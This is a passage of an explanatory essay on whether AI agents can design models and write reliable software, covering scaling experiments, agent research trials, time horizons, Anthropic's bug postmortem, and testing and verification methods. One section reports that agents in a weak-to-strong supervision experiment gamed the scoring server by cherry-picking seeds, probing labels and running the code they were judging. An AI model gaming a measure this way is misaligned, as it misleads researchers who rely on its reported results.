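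Training can't supply the unwritten facts about a particular company. A talented new engineer lacks them too, and won't know about the customer's script until somebody mentions it. Lattner recommends writing down more of the design and the reasons for it, because AI makes well-documented systems much easier to extend. An agent that could read those documents and was allowed to ask questions would be in much the same position as the new engineer.

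An agent has to choose an architecture before some of the information it needs exists. Whether the search program should support Java depends partly on what its owners want, and they may not have decided. A year later, users may also ask for something that no designer expected. An agent can work through five invented checkpoints in ten hours, but it would still have to wait the year to learn what users actually ask for.

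## Can AI systems choose the design of the next model?

Developers of a new model also make design decisions whose effects show late. They often can't be sure a decision was right until they have trained the model at full size, which costs too much to do for every idea.

A model's design includes its architecture, which is the structure of the neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. It also includes the training objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. For most of a language model's training, the objective is to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Developers also choose the data, including how often to repeat it, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. They must also decide which ideas to test. Anthropic says its staff, working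 with Claude, now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

### From small runs to large ones

Developers usually try ideas on small models first. To choose a data mix, for example, they train small models on several mixes, calculate the best proportions and train the large model on those, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes. The saving is enormous. A common estimate of the cost of a training run is

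c = 6pd

where p is the number of weights (also called parameters), d is the number of pieces of text and c is the number of arithmetic operations. A model with 10,000 times as many parameters and 10,000 times as much text therefore costs 100 million times as much to train. If the small run takes an hour on one chip, the large one takes 100 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 100,000 chips. Comparing two designs at that size takes two such runs.

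But the better design at a small size can be the worse one at a large size. In an invented example, p is in millions, and the losses of two designs are

design A: 1.8 + 3/p^0.25
design B: 1.8 + 9/p^0.5

At 16 million parameters, design A has a loss of 3.30 and design B has a loss of 4.05, so a developer who tests only that size picks A. The two designs have equal loss at 81 million parameters. At 10 billion, B has the lower loss, 1.89 compared with 2.10 for A.

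*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a case in which the better number of repetitions of the training data changed with model size. On Wikipedia text, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, only a little more than twice the size, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats, the unit of loss, which means that the model trained with 36 typically gave the correct next piece of text about 13% less probability. Measuring the small models more precisely wouldn't have prevented someone from choosing the wrong number for the larger one, because the reversal depends on how much each option's loss changes with size, which can't be measured at a single size.

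Testing a design at several sizes and extending the curve helps, but small errors grow. If a developer's estimate of the curve's exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted size-dependent part of the loss will be off by about 7% for a model 1,000 times larger. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two designs with similar losses.

Poor tuning causes another kind of error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random hyperparameter settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. If they compare two designs at the smaller size, one may win only because its settings were luckier. With four settings per size, the researchers found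 no regular relation between size and loss, and they needed 256 to predict the loss of larger models accurately.

Human researchers have made expensive mistakes of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on extra parameters and much less on extra data. As a result, developers trained early language models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method, including tuning, that matter most in small models.

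Lourie and colleagues are optimistic that careful small experiments can work. They used such experiments to decide where in the network to put the layers that rescale its internal numbers, and got the answer that the field had taken years to settle on. However, they knew that answer beforehand, and their largest model had 268 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have. They also expect choices about data to need different techniques.

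This method should suit AI agents well because they can run the search without special insight. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics chip, so trying 256 settings takes less than 256 chip-hours. Some of what looks like good judgement about designs may come from careful tuning.

Loss is also only a proxy for what users want. Benchmarks can't always replace it, because a small model may score no better than chance on a hard one, as *Signal and Noise* points out. The benchmark then can't show which of two designs is better. On a test with four options per question, small models of both designs would score about 25%, even if one design would do much better at full size.

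### Where a program can score the result

AI systems have already improved parts of model development in which a program can check each attempt. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that keeps a population of programs, has Gemini models modify the better ones, and runs and scores the results. The population resembles the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it contains algorithms rather than versions of the agent itself.

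AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small program that does much of a model's arithmetic, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the 23% refers to speed, that kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

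A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips. In two days, the agent found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. These are Google DeepMind's own claims about its product. The uses are real, but in most of them people had already decided what the software should do, and AlphaEvolve found a faster or more efficient way to do it.

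Claude's speedup on Anthropic's training-code task rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold within a year, but this task also specifies which model to train, so Claude does not have to decide whether another model would be better.

A more open-ended experiment at Anthropic comes closer to research. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model provides the training labels for a stronger one. The problem resembles one that people may face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the method recovers,

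PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training with the weak teacher's help. With invented accuracies of 60% for w and 80% for c, a PGR of 0.23 means that the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4%.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings in a forum. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 after five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods.

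The people and agents in this comparison did not work under equal conditions. The agents spent far more hours on the problem and were free to invent new methods. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the server that calculated the score, so some of the 0.97 may come from selecting lucky results. But the agents' best method also worked on two kinds of task that they had not used in their search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse.

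The agents also tried to game the measure. Some tested many random seeds, which are the arbitrary starting values of a training run, and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. On coding tasks, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries, but when they fixed the set-up, the agents found new tricks.

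The result did not carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it produced a gain of half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78. They also suspect that they applied it poorly, so its failure is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. More generally, they warn that an idea found on small models may fail on large ones, and that agents working with small models may reject ideas that need a more capable model. They believe this is why most ideas that relied on reinforcement learning failed in their experiment.

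### When volume can replace judgement

Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need research judgement, often called taste, if they can try enough different ideas. Their results support this for cheap experiments, although people still helped to vary the ideas by giving each agent a different vague suggestion to start from. The nine agents did much better this way than when they all started from the same instructions and soon settled on similar ideas.

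The price of an attempt determines how far this goes. If each idea works with probability q and the agent can afford n attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An agent with poor judgement, whose ideas work 2% of the time, has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts but only a 6% chance in three. A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time has a 66% chance in three. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment could make many attempts because each training run took less than two hours. A company choosing the design of its largest model gets much closer to three attempts than to 200.

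Small experiments can make some design decisions cheaper to test, but only if their results carry over to larger models. According to Lourie and colleagues, experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does, so somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that came without a score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed its work as they would review a submission.

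One task was to find out whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. Both require the agent to decide what to test and what would count as an answer, though neither involves designing a next model.

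The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues gave each one $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs, and extended the time limit from five days to six. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the engineering for the experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

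The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours and argued that no detector of the kind it was seeking could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents drew firm conclusions from tests that couldn't support them, as a developer would by rejecting a design after one badly tuned small run.

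AI reviewers also warned the agents about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same detector question and a different scaffold, failed in similar ways. It did find a realistic data set, but it used its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on hypotheses, which left little for developing one properly.

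Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. They had worked on their questions for months, and no human team attempted them in six days. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team argues that more time would not have helped agents that left so much of their budget unused. That is persuasive for these agents, but newer models may manage their time better, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

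OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In everyday work over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The share of tasks of this length that agents completed without help was therefore less than half of the reported success rate.

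That figure doesn't include the reasons people intervened. A researcher may have corrected a bad plan, supplied an undocumented fact or granted access to a machine, and only the bad plan would be evidence of poor judgement. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This share is weak evidence by itself, because a decision to cancel a large training run takes one sentence. More clearly, the company says that people still set the priorities and choose which ideas and results to pursue. Its next goal, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

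### Missing judgement or missing goals?

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran on a newer model than those in the weak-to-strong experiment, so a weaker model can't explain why they failed. They may have failed because they had no measurable goal.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects agents to take over hyperparameters and even some decisions about model architecture, because they are good at improving a single metric. But he argues that the builders of a leading model have to balance many metrics at once, and a change that helps with mathematics may harm the model's writing. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful.

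Experience with AlphaEvolve suggests that writing a good goal is hard. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the program that scores the candidates. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If writing the goal is the main obstacle, a company that can write down what it wants from its next model could leave much of the search to agents.

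The other possible explanation is that agents lack research judgement, meaning a sense of which ideas deserve a proper test, when the evidence is strong enough and when to start again. The detector question supports this because its goal was partly measurable. The agent could calculate how well a detector separated harmful changes in the data from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its method scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. Although the agent had a score to improve, it had relied mainly on artificial data, where a good score was weak evidence that the method would work on real changes.

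Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. For each one, it showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

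Suppose the 64% and 20% both hold for Mythos Preview, and every moment in a project is one of these two kinds. The model would then beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the researcher's choices were poor. So it may be useful as a second opinion when a project is going badly, but the test doesn't show that it should run the project. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still a reason to think judgement can get better with new models, as Anthropic argues.

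The two explanations overlap, because choosing what to measure takes judgement, but they lead to different predictions. Researchers could repeat the detector experiment with the same model and budget, and give some agents a score that the original researchers designed, based on hidden real data. If those agents produced good detectors, the lack of a goal would have been the main obstacle. If they still abandoned good ideas after weak tests, the problem would be judgement. Other agents could work without a score while an experienced researcher decided when to drop an approach. If they then produced good detectors, that would also suggest the problem was judgement.

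A company could test whether an agent can choose a new model's design by using records of its own earlier training runs. It could give the agent the small experiments that preceded a large run, hide the outcome and ask which of several designs performed best at full size. It could then compare the agent's answer with the predictions of researchers who didn't know the outcome and with the result of a simple formula that extends the loss curves. An agent that did no better than the formula would have shown no judgement beyond it. The company would have to use results that were absent from the agent's training data, and it would have few cases because it has trained few designs at full size. Like a codebase's history, the records would also leave out how the rejected designs would have performed.

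## Why do edge cases remain after the main function works?

Rare conditions cause trouble in all software, including the code that trains models and runs them for users. The search tool from the earlier example finds "login" in an ordinary folder, so its main function works. It may still fail on an empty file, a file in an unusual text encoding, a folder the user isn't allowed to open, or a folder that contains a link back to itself. Edge cases far outnumber ordinary cases because several of these conditions can occur together.

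Suppose the tool has ten settings that are either on or off, such as ignoring capital letters or skipping hidden files. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and five kinds of file and five kinds of folder bring the total to 25,600. Six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values for the ten settings, which is enough to trigger any fault that depends on only two settings. They may still miss a fault that needs a third condition.

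The result of a search can also depend on earlier operations. If the tool keeps an index of the files, a search may return a line from a deleted file. With ten possible operations, there are 100,000 sequences of five.

Timing adds more cases. If two agents update the same index at once and each update takes ten steps, the 20 steps can happen in

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

different orders. Some of them lose data, for example when both agents read the old index before either saves a new one. On a developer's machine, where only one agent runs, this never happens.

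Training data probably contains few examples of any one rare case, because most programs and their tests focus on ordinary use. Training a model with rewards from tests doesn't fill this gap by itself. If none of the tests includes a folder that links to itself, an agent that handles the loop gets the same reward as one that doesn't. The problem gets worse as programs grow. On SlopCodeBench, the agents passed a smaller share of error-handling tests at later checkpoints.

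### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

If a program fails with probability p on each run, its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than p, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If there is one failure, it takes about 4.7 million runs in total.

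Running a function that takes a millisecond 3 million times takes 50 minutes. Testing one version of a coding agent that many times would cost $360,000, at the 12 cents per programming exercise that Fu and colleagues paid in their experiments.

Each kind of input also has to be as common in the runs as it will be in real use. Three million searches for English words don't test the tool on Thai text. The way people use the tool also changes after release, and an attacker will choose inputs that ordinary users would never type.

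Small failure rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To have a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task, an AI agent needs to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them ruins the result, which is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step can reach 99.9% if it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. But it needs a sign that something is wrong, such as a crash or a failing test, and an untested edge case often produces neither.

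The same arithmetic applies when an AI system repeatedly changes its own software. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of introducing a hidden fault, 100 accepted changes have a 63% chance of introducing at least one.

### The gap between 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons give some idea of how quickly performance falls when people demand more reliability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. With the formula for that curve from the introduction, it is

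t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

METR estimated that GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The first length is about 5.5 times the second, so β is about 0.81. If the curve kept this shape, GPT-5 would reach 95% on tasks of about 4 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 30 seconds.

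These last two figures are only extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and one faulty task could change the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. He recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming METR's shape for the curve, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A small change in a model's ability can therefore change its horizon a lot within that range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon.

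Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, or at least four times as long. These estimates are highly uncertain even for slightly weaker models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

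The AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliable performance. He adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. METR expects that they will, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

If METR is right, AI systems reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50%. The 5.5-fold gap between the two horizons is about two and a half doublings, or ten months at one doubling every four months. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in early 2026 was already longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon the previous August. By the same reasoning, 99% reliability would lag 50% by nearly three years, though this estimate relies on a doubtful figure of 30 seconds for the 99% horizon.

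A 50% horizon also averages over tasks with very different success rates. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again can help with the tasks that have mixed results, but not with those it always fails. For example, if an agent consistently overlooks looping folders, a hundred more attempts may all have the same fault.

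METR's tasks are also more forgiving than much real work. Very few of them are what METR calls "punishing", a term quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. A mistake in the code that trains or serves a model can do far more damage than a failed benchmark task.

Naam uses data on real work to argue that the charts greatly overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

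Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Edge cases may explain some of it, but so may unclear instructions or missing knowledge of the company, and the figures don't separate these causes.

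METR has since widened its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

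Reliability also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the company's internal tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

### Three bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

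In August and September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) identifies what triggered each one. It doesn't attribute the bugs to AI-written code, so they are evidence that this kind of software is hard for anyone to write.

One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. At first, only 0.8% of requests were affected. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour two days later, 16% of requests were affected.

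About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The requests weren't independent, though, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had much worse service than others.

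The next fault came from an August 25 misconfiguration on Google's TPUs, one of the three kinds of chip that run Claude. A change meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug occurred only when several conditions combined. Claude chooses each token from the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero, and they added a workaround. The code dropped it because some calculations used 16-bit precision while the compiler had moved others to 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first.

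In late August 2025, the engineers fixed the difference and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The failures also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so turning on those tools to study the bug could make it disappear.

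Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. These evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This helps an agent finish a long task but also hides faults in the underlying software.

The evaluations were also too noisy. In an invented example, a bug affects 0.8% of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests from 80% to 40%, so the overall rate falls by only 0.32 percentage points. It would take about 62,500 test runs for that drop to be twice the standard error.

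User reports were confusing because the symptoms differed between platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the routine load change.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, along with more sensitive evaluations, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the servers that users reach. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. This removed a source of edge cases, which can be more effective than adding tests for them.

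### Why faults in training code may not cause a crash

If the training code calculates the loss slightly wrongly, training usually continues without an error message, and the reported loss still falls. The resulting model works, but not as well as it could have.

In October 2024, the developers of the training library Unsloth drew attention to a fault of this kind in several widely used training programs. When a batch of text is too large for a chip's memory, the program divides it into groups and combines their losses. For two groups, the correct and faulty calculations look like this:

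```python
# Correct: average over all tokens
loss = (sum_a + sum_b) / (n_a + n_b)

# Faulty: average the two averages
loss = (sum_a / n_a + sum_b / n_b) / 2
```

Suppose group A has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2, and group B has 100 tokens with an average loss of 4. The correct loss is 2.2, but the faulty code calculates 3.0. Each token in group B then has nine times as much influence on the weights as a token in group A. The two calculations agree if both groups have the same length, so a test with groups of equal length wouldn't reveal the fault.

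A fault in the training code is hard to notice from the finished model, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without it. Comparing the model with the previous one doesn't help if both were trained with the same code. Retraining with corrected code would show the fault's effect, but for a leading model that could take months.

A small, direct test takes far fewer resources. Dividing a batch into groups shouldn't change the loss, so a program can calculate the loss both ways for many random batches and look for differences. Somebody has to think of this rule, but the program can then find the batches that break it.

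### Searching for rare cases automatically

The simplest way to find more edge cases is to run more tests. In 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that was then a standard benchmark. A language model wrote some new inputs, and a program altered them to produce many more. The researchers ran a reference solution on every input to get the expected answer.

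When a coding benchmark was expanded to include about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The expansion also exposed defects in the human-written reference solutions for 11% of the problems. Current models solve these problems easily, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows how many failures a small set of tests can miss.

Adding tests helps less when they resemble each other. For example, a thousand tests with ordinary English words may add less than one test with a semicolon. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that tests written by language models often follow similar patterns, and that uninformative tests can make faults harder to diagnose.

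In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates the inputs. Here is a rule for a version of the search tool that takes a list of lines and returns the positions of those containing a word:

```python
@given(word=text(min_size=1), lines=lists(text()))
def test_search(word, lines):
    expected = [i for i, line in enumerate(lines) if word in line]
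    assert search(word, lines) == expected
```

The rule compares the tool with a slower version that is simple enough to trust. If the tool treats a full stop as matching any character, the library will probably find the error after some random attempts. It then shortens the failing example, perhaps to a search for "." in a line containing only "0". A pass means the rule held for the inputs the library tried, so an input it rarely generates may still fail.

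AI agents can also write these rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read the documentation and code of 100 popular Python packages, propose properties and test them. They reviewed a sample of its bug reports and found that 56% described valid bugs. One report led to a fix in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function for drawing random numbers sometimes returned negative values, which should have been impossible.

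Fuzzing usually needs even less information about what a program should do. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of altered inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. It mainly detects crashes, freezes and illegal use of memory, so it is good at finding security holes. It won't detect that a search returned the wrong line unless someone adds a check, and it wouldn't detect that a model trained slightly worse.

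A fuzzer can run a faulty line without triggering the fault, because the program also has to be in the right state. Anthropic's announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they may be too weak, or the change may not have altered the program's behaviour.

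Mutation testing gives an agent a measurable goal when it writes tests. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), Foster, Gulati and colleagues had a language model create privacy-related faults and then write tests to catch them. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests. But mutation testing can only change code that exists. If a search tool has no code for folders that link to themselves, mutation testing won't reveal that a test for them is missing.

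### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input. A person or a model states a property mathematically and writes a proof that the code satisfies it, and another program checks each step. The checker rejects a wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. For a narrow property, this gives the kind of certainty Schmidhuber wanted for the Gödel machine.

Models have become much better at writing these proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that it met them. The models succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, which usually needs more detailed proofs. On the easier task of completing the verification of existing Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

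A larger example followed in 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* how his colleague Kim Morrison used Claude to convert the compression library zlib to Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every x

This guarantee is useful, but a function that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The proof shows only that no data is lost, so checking that the files get smaller requires other properties or tests.

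Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-language researcher, later fuzzed the Lean version more than 100 million times. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he did find one in the software that runs Lean programs. He also found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The program depended on this code even though the proof didn't cover it.

Anthropic's compiler bug illustrates the same limit. A proof about the source code would normally rely on the compiler translating it correctly, but here the compiler was at fault. A proof that training code calculates the loss correctly also would not show whether a lower loss makes the model more useful.

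### When the code and its tests share a mistake

All of these methods except basic fuzzing depend on someone stating what the program should do. Suppose the request for the search tool says "find every line that contains the word". Its developers may or may not want a search for "login" to find "Login" too. An agent that assumes capital letters matter will write code that treats the two words as different, then write tests and even a proof based on the same assumption. The code will pass all of these checks even if the developers wanted both words to match.

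Models can also write formal specifications, but in 2025 they often got them wrong. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues' benchmark of small Lean programs, the best model's specifications allowed all correct behaviour and no incorrect behaviour for only about half the tasks. A developer who relies on a wrong specification could prove that a program satisfies it even though the program doesn't do what the developer intended.

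When the expected answers come from existing code, as in SpecForge, they can be wrong. If the original code has a bug, its incorrect output becomes the expected answer, and a corrected version will fail.

Having a separate author write the tests reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson studied a closely related question, whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

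Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more inputs. Six never failed on those inputs, and most of the others gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

On 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. That is far more shared failures than we would expect if the versions failed independently. The students hadn't copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

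The experiment concerned whole programs, but the reasoning also applies to tests, because both depend on how someone understands the task. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of requests, and a separate test author independently misreads 10%. At most 1% of requests will then have code and tests based on the same misreading. If the test author instead repeats 60% of the agent's misreadings, 6% of requests will.

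Using a model from another company may not provide much independence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to test questions. In one large data set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the figure for code could be quite different.

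A test author who has information from outside the request can help more than another reader of the same request. The developers could ask the person who requested the tool about capital letters, or look at what users actually search for. An agent could do this too if it had permission.

### Whether models now find more than human reviewers

The strongest models have found security bugs in widely used code that people had missed for many years. The FFmpeg bug is a clear example, because many skilled people had the chance to find it. A project's maintainers had also missed the vulnerability that an AI agent found during Cognition's benchmark audit. Agents can read far more code than reviewers have time for.

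People still need to check the flaws that a model reports. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, describes an analysis of curl with Mythos Preview that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team judged that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Curl had already been through many human and automated reviews, so there may have been little left to find. Stenberg thinks AI tools are much better at finding security flaws than older code analysis tools.

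Models do less well when finding a fault requires deciding what the software is for. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, the AI agents missed more of the overly lenient tests than the engineers did. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Although designing an evaluation is a different task from reviewing code, both involve anticipating problems that nobody has listed.

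According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's research staff also think AI is worse than they are at judging code quality. These are the opinions of people comparing AI with themselves, though they use the agents every day.

These cases don't amount to a fair comparison between models and reviewers, because the two had different code, time and instructions. Researchers could give both the same programs and the same budget, but they would still need to know how many faults neither side found. They can estimate this from the overlap. If reviewers find a faults, the model finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

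N ≈ a × b / m

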